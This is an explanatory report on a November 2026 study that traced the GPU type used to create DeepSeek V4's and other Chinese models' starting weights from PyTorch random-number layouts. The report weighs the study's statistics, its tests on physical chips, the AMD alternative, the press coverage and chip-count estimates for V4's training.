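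The layout can't distinguish chips with the same count. Unemployment Labs notes that an H800, which DeepSeek could have bought lawfully in 2023, looks the same as an H100 or H200. The method is therefore much better at distinguishing Hopper from Blackwell than at distinguishing legal Hopper chips from illegal ones.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that two imaginary chips run two threads per SM. Chip A has two SMs and therefore four threads, while chip B has three SMs and six threads. Each has to fill a table of 12 cells using the same seed, which gives the threads these lists:

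| Thread | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 (chip B only) | 6 | 2 | not needed |
| 6 (chip B only) | 1 | 9 | not needed |

Chip A needs three rounds to fill the table, and chip B needs two:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
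| Chip A | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Chip B | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9 |

The first four cells hold the same numbers on both chips. Chip A then returns to thread 1, while chip B still has two threads that haven't written a number yet. The second numbers of threads 1 to 4 (1, 7, 4 and 8) land in cells 5 to 8 on chip A, but in cells 7 to 10 on chip B. From the fifth cell on, no cell holds the same number on both chips.

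The same thing happens with real chips, on a much larger scale. In a table of 500 million weights, the B200 and GB200 layouts would share only the first 303,104 cells, or about 0.06 percent. Each thread would write about 1,650 numbers on a B200 and about 1,606 on a GB200. PyTorch would also start the next table at different points in the two chips' lists.

Programmers first knew this effect as a nuisance. In *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, a user generated a million random numbers from the same seed on three Nvidia chips. The consecutive numbers 0.5954 and 0.2597 started at position 125,952 on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, and at position 221,184 on an A100 (counting from zero).

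Those positions equal the two chips' thread counts. The RTX 3090 has 82 SMs that run up to 1,536 threads each, and the A100 has 108 that run up to 2,048. Each chip starts its second round at that position. The H100 has more threads than either, so at cell 221,184 it was still in its first round and wrote a different number. The reply on the forum called this expected behavior, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same results on different setups.

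Users of Diffusers, an image-generation library from the company Hugging Face, ran into the same problem in 2022. In a discussion that Lightrun copied under the title *Use consistent random number generation across hardware*, one user complained that identical settings gave different results on different machines. The user suggested generating the random numbers on the CPU, where they seemed to be the same whatever the hardware.

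### Why initialization is easier to trace than training

Chips also differ slightly in their arithmetic, which affects every later step of training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* so that customers could check that a company had trained a model as promised. They trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, the same seed and PyTorch's settings for repeatable results, but the resulting weights still differed.

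One cause is that computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the paper's example, adding 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2 gives two different 16-bit results, depending on which of the last two is added first. GPUs with different numbers of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) divide up large sums differently, and these small differences build up over a long training run.

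Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly across the three GPU types for models of up to 117 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth the size of V4-Pro. They calculated at higher precision and had the trainer record how certain results were rounded. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the matrix arithmetic of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. An auditor would need DeepSeek's unpublished training data and settings to replay V4's training with either technique, but far less information to reconstruct its starting weights.

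A different method can identify the chip a model is running on. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, a 2025 paper, describes how to do this by sending the model inputs and examining its outputs. When the researchers had access to the weights, they could tell GPUs apart with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy. The method could help a customer check which hardware a cloud company was using, but it wouldn't show which chips the developer used to train the model.

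### Why traces survive training

Some weights barely change during training. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve tokens that never appear in the training text. The model has no examples of those tokens to learn from, so their rows can stay almost the same. Many developers also shrink weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large, but the numbers in an unused row stay in the same proportion to each other. For example, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6 might become 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3.

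Most other weights change far more. Training adds a long series of adjustments to each starting value, and their total can be much larger than that value. But the adjustments don't systematically cancel the starting value, so weights that started high tend to end up very slightly higher than they otherwise would. Owen quotes Unemployment Labs calling this a "weak but measurable relationship".

The relationship is too weak to see in a single weight, but a large table contains enough weights to measure it. Statisticians express the strength of such a relationship as a correlation, r, which is 0 for unrelated numbers and 1 for a perfect match. In a table of N weights, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√N. Dividing r by this amount gives the strength of the match in "sigma", the usual unit for how far a result stands above random variation:

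strength ≈ r × √N

If r is only 0.01, the starting values account for a ten-thousandth of the variation in the final weights. But with 100 million weights, √N is 10,000 and the match reaches 100 sigma, well above the 5 sigma at which physicists usually claim a discovery.

A test with the right seed but the wrong layout would probably miss the trace. If the model started on a GB200 and an investigator tested the B200 layout, only the first 303,104 of the 100 million cells would be correct. By the same arithmetic, the expected strength would fall to about 0.3 sigma, a level that often occurs by chance.

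Separate research supports the idea that the effects of a seed can last through training. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, gave an untrained language model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which token it predicted next. Although the model had learned nothing, about 20 percent of the tokens accounted for 80 percent of its predictions, and changing the seed changed which tokens it predicted most often.

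The researchers then trained the model and tested it on the same sequences. Its preferences among the favored tokens still had a correlation of about 0.006 with those of the untrained version. Chance could easily produce a figure that small for any single token, but the average over the whole set stayed above the level expected by chance. As training went on, the correlation leveled off rather than falling to zero.

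Tong and colleagues also trained models from four seeds and compared each with its own untrained version. The probability of seeing such a strong relationship by chance was below 1 percent in every case, and less than one in a billion in one of them. When they compared models that had started from different seeds, the probabilities were 21 to 68 percent, so there was no sign of a relationship. They could still detect a model's origin after training it further on simple stories, a very different collection of texts.

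The final version of *SeedPrints*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues that other fingerprinting methods become unreliable during large-scale pretraining because they depend on patterns that emerge only after substantial training.

This is good evidence that training doesn't erase the effects of a seed, but only indirect evidence that chips can be traced. The researchers examined models' outputs, whereas Unemployment Labs examined the weights. The researchers also had the untrained models for comparison, which nobody outside DeepSeek has for V4. They were trying to work out which models descended from which, so their results aren't evidence about SM counts.

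### Recovering the seed and the layout

Outsiders don't have the starting weights, so they have to reconstruct them by trial and error. Suppose someone trained the 12-cell table from the earlier example and published the result: 6, 2, 8, 4, 5, 2, 1, 7, 5, 7, 3, 8. An investigator already suspects the right seed and wants to know which chip filled the table.

The first four cells start the same on both chips and can't distinguish them, so the investigator compares cells 5 to 8 with each chip's layout. The published numbers differ from chip B's starting values by a total of 2, and from chip A's by 13. This suggests chip B. The investigator then checks cells 9 to 12, which played no part in that choice. The differences are 4 for chip B and 17 for chip A, so the conclusion holds.

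According to Owen, the study followed the same procedure. The researchers tried candidate seeds and thread counts, picked the combination that best reproduced the pattern in the weights, and then tested it unchanged on weights they had kept out of the search.

The search is much harder with real models because the investigator doesn't know the seed and no single chip can hold a model as large as V4-Pro. At two bytes per weight, its 1.6 trillion weights would fill 3.2 terabytes, or the memory of 18 GB200s, before training begins. Developers therefore spread the weights over many chips, and each chip may fill only part of a table. The investigator may have to guess how the developer divided the tables as well as how many threads filled them.

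Unemployment Labs searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some wrong combinations will score well by chance. A standard approximation for the best chance score in n unrelated attempts is √(2 ln n) sigma, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 6 trillion attempts this gives 7.7, close to the study's figure of about 8. A score of 6 sigma would be impressive in a single test, but as the best result of this search it would not be evidence that the combination is correct.

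Testing the chosen combination on weights kept out of the search solves this problem. The investigator tests only that one combination, so there is only one opportunity for a chance match. If the combination is wrong, a score of 5 sigma or more should occur only about once in 3.5 million tests.

The search also works only if the developer chose a seed that investigators try. PyTorch accepts about 18 quintillion seeds, 3 million times the number of combinations in the study, but many people use short or memorable numbers. The *SeedPrints* experiments, for instance, used 42, 123, 1000 and 2000. If a developer used a long random seed, the search would probably find nothing, whichever chip had filled the tables. A failed search is therefore not evidence that a lab lacked Blackwell chips.

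An investigator can also check a match by running PyTorch with the recovered settings on the chip in question to see whether the hardware produces the calculated layout. Unemployment Labs did this for two of the models it examined.

### Avoiding, removing or faking the trace

A developer can avoid the trace by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor, as the Diffusers user suggested, so that the GPU's thread count doesn't affect them. This would take little computation compared with a large training run, and a developer might do it simply to make experiments repeatable.

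A developer can also hide the trace afterward by shuffling the units inside the neural network, which have no natural order, and rearranging the connected weights to match. The model then gives practically the same answers, but the numbers are no longer in the cells where the chip put them. Even if DeepSeek tried to remove signs of American chips, as the US official predicted, it may not have known about this one, because Unemployment Labs published its study more than six months after V4 came out.

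A programmer can also fake a Blackwell layout by making another chip write the same Philox numbers in the same order. Specially configured AMD chips can produce the Blackwell layouts. A Hopper is very unlikely to produce one by accident, since it has only 132 SMs in use and PyTorch sets the thread count from the number of SMs it detects. A Chinese lab would also have little reason to make its model look as if it came from banned hardware.

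The trace also dates from before training begins, so it does not directly show which chips trained the model. Developers commonly create the starting weights on the chips that will do the training, because those chips need the weights in their memory. But a lab could create the weights on a few Blackwells, save them to a file and do all the training on Hoppers. The layout would be the same as if Blackwells had done the training too.

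## What the November 2026 study of DeepSeek's weights found

On November 12, 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue and his nonprofit, Unemployment Labs, published the results of applying this method to models from DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. DeepSeek-V3 matched a Hopper chip, as DeepSeek had disclosed. The V4 models matched Blackwell chips, with V4-Flash matching a B200 or B300 and V4-Pro a GB200 or GB300. The study offered technical evidence for an allegation that officials and reporters had made for months without publishing any.

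The evidence that a Blackwell chip created V4-Flash's starting values is very strong. The evidence for V4-Pro is somewhat weaker, because fewer of the checks cover that model. The claim that Blackwells also trained the two models is an inference, though a reasonable one.

DePue used to work for a company that accuses DeepSeek of copying its models. This possible bias matters less than an anonymous official's would, because the result is based on files that anyone can download.

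### Results for DeepSeek and other labs

| Lab | Latest model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026): B200 or B300; V4-Pro (April 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026): B200 or B300 |
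| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | The newest models DePue could read | None |
| Meituan | None | None; LongCat-2.0 has no Nvidia trace |

The six models that match Blackwell may come from only five pretraining runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with further post-training.

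Going by release dates, DeepSeek was the first of the four labs to publish a model with a Blackwell trace. This contradicts ChinaTalk's April description of DeepSeek as stuck on old Hoppers while its Chinese competitors found ways to get newer chips.

The labs in the lower part of the table are a useful comparison because, if the method tended to find Blackwell in any recent model, it should have found it in theirs too. But these results don't show that the labs had no Blackwells, since a developer can build a new model on an older one's weights and the old trace then carries over. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2.7-Code, published six weeks before K3. Most of that model goes back to weights created on Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

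Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large systems of chips designed specifically for AI. The lack of an Nvidia trace is weak evidence for this claim, because a search can also fail if the developer chose an unusual seed.

### Ruling out coincidence

In a search of about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The six models that match Blackwell have top scores of 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that Unemployment Labs reports scored 20. By the approximation given earlier, √(2 ln n), a search would need about 10<sup>87</sup> attempts to produce a score of 20 by chance.

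The best-matching layout also stands out clearly from the alternatives. A chart from the study, reproduced in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) on the financial news site Brave New Coin, shows the match peaking at 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) for V3, 148 for V4-Flash and 152 for Kimi K3.

Scores this high rule out coincidence, but the method could still contain a mistake. If DePue misunderstood how PyTorch divides the work on a particular chip, for example, every score could be high and the conclusion about the hardware still wrong.

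### Checking the method on known models

DePue checked for such mistakes by applying the method to 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. The results matched the developers' statements every time. A method that was wrong about one model in eight would have only about a 4 percent chance of getting all 24 right.

DePue could look up the answers, so the test wasn't blind. But the researchers scored each match on weights they had kept out of the search, so they had little room to steer the result.

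Nvidia used the GB200 for one phase of training Nemotron-3 Ultra, according to the model's technical report. The method gives 152 SMs for that model, the same number as for V4-Pro.

A much larger test would be hard to arrange because few developers disclose which chips they trained on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked for this information in the documentation of the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models as of May 2026. Zhipu was the only notable lab it found to have disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The newest Zhipu model that DePue could read matches Hopper, which is consistent with that disclosure because a lab can use different chips for different models.

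### Tests on physical chips

DePue also ran the recovered settings for two models on real hardware. Antipov (2026) gives the results in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab.

The test of V4-Flash used 469 rows of weights that had barely changed from their starting values. An ordinary copy of PyTorch running on a B300 reproduced 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99. In 445 rows, or 95 percent, every number was identical to the last bit. DePue tried the same test on an H100 and could not recover the values.

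These rows may also explain the study's highest score, 1,385 sigma. Rows in a language model often contain 4,096 numbers, and a nearly perfect match across 469 rows of that length would score about 1,386 sigma.

The remaining 24 rows don't count much against the result, because training may have altered them slightly and 16 of them still had a correlation above 0.99. No other combination of seed and chip could plausibly reproduce hundreds of long rows exactly by chance.

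The B300 and the B200 have the same number of SMs, so the test doesn't show which of them DeepSeek used. This doesn't matter under the export rules, because both chips far exceed the limits.

For Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training. Unemployment Labs reports no such test for V4-Pro, so the finding for DeepSeek's larger model depends on the statistical match. The K3 test supports that finding a little, because it confirmed that a real GB200 produces the layout found in V4-Pro.

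### The AMD alternative

Unemployment Labs identified one other chip that could have left the same traces, AMD's MI300X, which competes with Nvidia's AI chips. Operators can configure it to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. Owen reports that the researchers tried this and got the same layouts as on Blackwell.

The researchers distinguished Nvidia chips from AMD chips using a calculation for which the two sometimes give very slightly different results. They found 377 values in V4-Flash where the results should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly. If DeepSeek had used AMD chips, most of the values should have matched AMD's result instead, so this rules out AMD for V4-Flash.

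The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models, probably because differences this small are visible only where a starting value has survived almost digit for digit. Unemployment Labs still considers AMD very unlikely, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

That argument is slightly weaker for V4-Pro than it would have been for V4-Flash. A full MI300X has 304 processing units, so 152 is exactly half a chip, and someone might have a practical reason to split one in half. It is harder to think of a reason to use 148.

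Other evidence, however, makes it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the larger version on AMD chips. V4's technical report shows that the company wrote the training software for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also created the smaller model's starting values on an Nvidia chip. AMD's own software ran V4 poorly in the first days after the release, which would be surprising if DeepSeek had just trained the larger version on AMD hardware.

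The MI300X also requires a US license for export to China. If DeepSeek used it for V4-Pro, the official was wrong about the chip for that model, but DeepSeek would still have had access to restricted American hardware.

### From starting values to training

DeepSeek could have created the starting values on a few Blackwell chips and then trained both models on Hopper chips, so Unemployment Labs writes that the trace "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training".

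This would be odd, however, because DeepSeek would have had to depart from the usual practice twice, using one type of Blackwell machine for V4-Flash and another for V4-Pro. A lab with only a few Blackwells for experiments would gain nothing from doing so.

Developers who disclose their hardware normally name the chips that trained the model, while DePue's method identifies the chips that created the model's starting values. The two matched for all 24 models with known hardware, which suggests that labs don't often use different chip generations for these two steps.

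This evidence is limited for two reasons. Some of those developers may have had only one generation of chips and so could not have mixed generations, whereas DeepSeek certainly had Hoppers and could have used them alongside any Blackwells it had. Developers who disclose their hardware may also differ from those who don't.

DeepSeek may also have trained V4 on a mixture of chips. Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, contains parts from two chip generations. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and DeepSeek could have moved a later stage to Huawei's Ascend chips without disturbing the trace. But the starting values date from just before pretraining, which takes most of the computing. If the chips that created those values also began the training, DeepSeek used Blackwells for at least part of pretraining.

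The traces also indicate roughly when DeepSeek had access to the chips. The study assumes that V4-Pro trained for two to three months, and DeepSeek still had to do the post-training before the release on April 24, so it would have created the starting values by about January 2026. This fits The Information's report from December 2025 that DeepSeek was already using Blackwells to develop its next model.

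### What the weights can't reveal about location and legality

A chip produces the same starting values in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia. The layout does not depend on who owns the chip or how they got it. Unemployment Labs explicitly leaves open whether anyone violated export controls.

This matters because Chinese labs had more than one way to use Blackwells. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), published two days before the study, quotes Lian Jye Su, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, who told AFP that Chinese companies were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models". The article mentions smuggled chips and computing centers abroad as possible sources.

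Moonshot is an example of the second possibility. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in the summer that the company had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If Moonshot created Kimi K3 there, the model's weights would look exactly as they do now. The trace in V4-Pro could likewise have come from a smuggled rack in China or a rented one abroad. Renting from an independent data center was probably legal under the rules at the time.

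The study therefore supports the official's claim about the type of chip but adds nothing to the claim about Inner Mongolia.

### Press accounts that went further

In a post on X, DePue went further than the study, claiming to have "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four labs had "built their newest models" on Blackwell chips. The evidence for the starting values nearly deserves that description, at least for V4-Flash, but "built" suggests the whole training process. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), an article in a Polish computer magazine, quotes the post and describes the evidence as merely circumstantial. That understates the strength of the match itself but fairly describes what the match implies about training.

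The study is not entirely consistent either. Its summary distinguishes between creating a model's starting values and training it, but its first main finding is that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained". A reporter in a hurry could take that as the study's result.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* presents the study as strong evidence that the labs trained on Blackwells. According to Owen, the technology site TechCrunch also stated that the labs had trained the models on restricted chips.

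*Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site SFist, suggests that, given the results, Alice Huang and Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, may have gained illegal access to the chips. That may be true, but a model's weights don't show who supplied the chips.

Barmann also writes that the Chinese companies began training on Blackwell between April and October 2026, but the models came out in those months, and DeepSeek must have created V4's starting values well before April. The same article says Nvidia could still sell the older Hopper chips to China, although selling the H800 without a license became unlawful in October 2023 and the H200 also needed a license.

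Other outlets kept closer to the evidence. Outlook India raised the possibility that Chinese firms had used data centers abroad. *黃仁勳真完了？* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, reported that the study had caught Elon Musk's attention, but cited experts who cautioned that matching hardware doesn't prove that a company acquired it illegally.

### Independent checks

DePue published scripts and weight samples for five models, including V3, so that others could repeat some of the tests. Jones points out that releasing code is not independent replication. Running DePue's scripts on the published samples checks the arithmetic, but would not reveal an error in how DePue selected or extracted those samples.

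A more independent check would start from the files that DeepSeek published. The checker would need to try only the combination that worked, rather than repeat the search through trillions of them. For V4-Flash, the checker would take the 469 rows from DeepSeek's files, run PyTorch with the recovered seed on a rented B300 and an H100, and compare the results. Both runs would need the right software version and settings.

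On November 16, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings, though they had been out for only four days. The main results for V4-Flash would be unusually easy to disprove if wrong, since anyone with access to one Blackwell server can run the test. A lab that knows it used different hardware could also run it and publish the result. V4-Pro is harder to check because DePue's case for it depends on a weak relationship across very many weights.

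Accounts of the study differ. Owen, who consulted it on November 14, gives it a different title, and Antipov gives higher estimates of how many chips the labs needed. Unemployment Labs probably revised the text soon after publishing it. Owen and Antipov agree on which chips the models match.

### The forecast that DeepSeek would remove the evidence

In February the official told Reuters that the United States believed DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of American chips. If DeepSeek tried, it missed hundreds of rows in the published V4-Flash that were exactly as a Blackwell chip had written them.

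DeepSeek could easily have removed the clearest part of the trace. The preserved rows probably belong to tokens that never appeared in the training text, so overwriting them with zeros or new random numbers would not have affected ordinary answers. DePue could then not have reproduced the rows on a B300 or used them to rule out AMD. To hide the fainter relationship in the rest of the weights, DeepSeek would also have had to rearrange the model's internal units.

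DeepSeek probably didn't know that this trace existed. It also doesn't seem to have made a thorough effort to hide its use of Nvidia hardware in general, since its technical report and published code both point to Nvidia chips. It left out the type and number of training chips, which the official might count as removing an indicator, but DeepSeek could have had other reasons for this.

The forecast was therefore wrong about this trace, and it cannot be tested for any others that DeepSeek may have successfully removed. This error only slightly weakens the official's central claim, because a government can know which chips a company has and still misjudge what the company will do next.

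Jones treats the February allegation as context for the study, not as independent confirmation, because the official disclosed no evidence. But the study did test the allegation, because the official named Blackwell two months before DeepSeek published V4's weights, and those weights could have matched Hopper, as V3's did and several other Chinese labs' weights still do.

The method may be less useful for future models. A lab that wants to hide which chips it used now knows it can easily create the starting values on an ordinary processor. DeepSeek can no longer do this for V4, because other people have copies of the original files.

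## How many chips V4 needed

Anyone can estimate how many chips a model needed from its size and the amount of text it learned from, though its weights don't reveal how many were actually used. Unemployment Labs estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for V4-Pro and 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash. The alleged cluster of several thousand smuggled chips would have been large enough. But the H800s that DeepSeek already had could probably have done the same work more slowly, so the estimates make the allegation plausible without showing that it is true.

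### The calculation

Researchers estimate the computing needed for pretraining with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

To predict a token, a chip does one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and learned from 33 trillion tokens:

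6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

With 32 trillion tokens, the minimum DeepSeek gives for both models, the result is 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about three times as much as V3 needed. V4-Flash needed about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, somewhat less than V3.

The number of chips then depends on how fast each one works and for how long:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

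Unemployment Labs assumed that V4-Pro's training run lasted two to three months at 35 percent utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. A GB200 has a peak speed of 2.5 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, so at 35 percent it does 0.875 petaFLOPS of useful work. In 60 days it completes about 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and training V4-Pro in that time would take about 2,140 chips. A 90-day run would take about 1,430.

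The study's best estimate is therefore at the high end of what its assumptions give. The same is true of V4-Flash. If training took six to eight weeks, as the study assumed, 650 to 870 B200s would be enough at 16-bit speeds, compared with the study's estimate of 1,000 to 1,500. The study's estimates seem to include some allowance for work the formula leaves out.

It is reasonable to allow for more computation than the formula gives. For V3, the formula gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues calculated about 250 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, a new way of connecting V4's layers increased processing time by up to 6.7 percent. Training was also unstable at times, and the engineers had to go back to earlier saved versions and repeat some of the work. They eventually found a remedy that slowed training by about 20 percent, but they switched it on only when needed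 and considered the overall slowdown negligible.

### Checking the formula on V3

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 to test the method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those GPU hours, or about 54 days on the full cluster.

The formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for V3. If each H800 ran at 35 percent of its 16-bit peak of 0.989 petaFLOPS, finishing in 54 days would take about 2,030 chips, which is within 1 percent of the true number. Unemployment Labs' version of this check gives 2,000 to 2,500.

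The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimate uses the known length of the run. Someone who knew only that training took two to three months would have estimated 1,220 to 1,830 chips. V3 also reached almost exactly 35 percent utilization by this measure, so an estimate that takes its utilization assumption from V3 will match V3.

The check does show that the 35 percent figure should be applied to the chip's 16-bit peak speed, even for a model trained largely at 8 bits. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculations at 8 bits, where an H800 is twice as fast as at 16 bits. But using 35 percent of the 8-bit peak would give only about 1,000 chips, half the real number, because some of the work still used higher precision and the chips also spent time moving data.

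### How the assumptions change the answer

DeepSeek's software might have used Blackwell chips more or less efficiently than it used H800s. For pretraining a model of V3's size and design on 256 of its own chips, Nvidia reports 1.648 petaFLOPS per chip on the GB300, which it calls a world record, and 0.606 in earlier tests on the GB200. Much of the difference comes from software. On the same GB300 racks, better software raised the speed by half in six months, and two other software packages became about six and ten times as fast.

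For the low end, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining on H800s. The table applies these figures to V4-Pro.

| Assumption | Useful petaFLOPS per chip | Chips for 60 days | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of 8-bit peak | 1.75 | 1,070 | 710 |
| Nvidia's record on the GB300 | 1.65 | 1,140 | 760 |
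| 35% of 16-bit peak | 0.875 | 2,140 | 1,430 |
| Nvidia's earlier GB200 result | 0.61 | 3,090 | 2,060 |
| 15% of 16-bit peak | 0.375 | 4,990 | 3,330 |

These results run from about 700 to 5,000 chips, close to the study's full range of 750 to 6,000. The first row is probably too optimistic, since DeepSeek would have had to beat Nvidia's record on Nvidia's own hardware. The 4-bit format that DeepSeek introduced in post-training doesn't lower the numbers, because pretraining used 8-bit software and DeepSeek notes that multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit data is no faster on existing chips.

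The length of the run matters just as much, because doubling it halves the number of chips needed. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long V4-Pro's pretraining took.

Even with this uncertainty, if DeepSeek had only a few hundred Blackwells, it must have done most of the pretraining on other chips. Pretraining V4-Pro on 250 GB200s would take about 17 months at 35 percent of the 16-bit speed, and about nine months at Nvidia's record speed. Several thousand Blackwells, the number The Information reported, would have been enough. With 3,000 GB200s, the run would take about six weeks at the slower speed.

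### The size and cost of such a cluster

The study's best estimate for V4-Pro corresponds to 28 to 35 GB200 racks. At 120 kilowatts each, the racks would draw about 3.4 to 4.2 megawatts.

Unemployment Labs assumes that each chip costs about $70,000, based on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the V4-Pro cluster would cost $140 million to $175 million, and the V4-Flash cluster $70 million to $105 million. Smuggled chips could cost more, because middlemen charge for the risk.

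DeepSeek could probably have afforded this. SemiAnalysis wrote in early 2025 that it was confident the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. The firm's more detailed estimate for DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, was $1.63 billion for servers alone.

### Whether V4 needed Blackwell chips

DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 180,000 hours on the older H800 chips per trillion tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so at the same efficiency it would have needed about 238,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens, or 7.9 million hours for 33 trillion tokens.

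On the same 2,048 H800s, pretraining would take about 160 days for V4-Pro and about 41 days for V4-Flash. DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3, so it had enough time to pretrain both models one after the other on the cluster it had used for V3. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip hour, the range Denain and Wu use, V4-Pro's pretraining would cost $12 million to $24 million.

The 2,048 chips would have had enough memory to train V4-Pro. Together they have about 164 terabytes. Storing the model's 1.6 trillion weights and the values used to adjust them would take about 19 terabytes, if training kept 12 bytes per weight.

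The connections between servers might have slowed the run somewhat. Zhao and colleagues write that each eight-chip server has eight network cards running at 400 gigabits a second, which gives each chip 50 gigabytes a second. V4-Pro's experts do 6,144 operations for every byte they exchange. At the speed V3 achieved, an H800 would need about 56 gigabytes a second if all that data left the server. Some of it would stay inside, so the network would have been roughly fast enough.

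Five months is still a long time to commit an entire cluster to one model. Competitors would release several models in the meantime, and a mistake discovered late could waste months of work. DeepSeek would therefore have had a good reason to want faster chips. But V4's size alone is not evidence that it had them, because a threefold increase over V3 was possible with the chips it had used before. Tom's Hardware, however, took DeepSeek's plan to scale up pretraining as a sign in December 2025 that its engineers expected better access to computing power.

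### DeepSeek's other chips

DeepSeek probably had more than 2,048 H800s. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, testimony to the House science committee, gives SemiAnalysis' breakdown of the chips held by DeepSeek and High-Flyer:

| Chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
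| H100 | at least 10,000 | No |

If the estimate is right, DeepSeek's 10,000 H800s alone had about as much computing power as 4,000 GB200s, which is more than V4-Pro needed, according to the study. Together, the H800s could have pretrained V4-Pro in about 33 days. The H20s would have added less computing power per chip, because Nvidia had to keep the H20's total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, less than a third of the H800's.

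However, the estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and DeepSeek may not have been able to use all the chips together. Its engineers said they had connected only slightly more than 2,000 H800s in one network. Some of the others may have been in different places or used to answer users' queries.

The number of H100s DeepSeek had is particularly uncertain. 3DTested reports that three people told Reuters the company had some, but far fewer than 50,000. The H200 was not a lawful alternative for V4, because shipments to China were still stalled in late February 2026, according to the Deccan Herald version of the Reuters story.

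### Experiments and failed runs

This section has so far covered only the pretraining runs that produced the published models. A lab also needs chips to test ideas, generate training data and sometimes do runs that it later abandons. SemiAnalysis points out that one technique DeepSeek used in V3, which reduces the memory needed for long texts, took several months and many chip hours to develop.

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The last two figures are more relevant to DeepSeek because those companies are also Chinese and much smaller than OpenAI. All three estimates are rough, and MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of a single video model.

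At V3's efficiency, pretraining the two V4 models would take about 9.9 million H800 hours in total. If that was 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the computing DeepSeek used for research and development, the full amount would have been about 44 million to 103 million hours. Ten thousand H800s running nonstop would need 6 to 14 months to supply that, and DeepSeek also needed chips for its public service.

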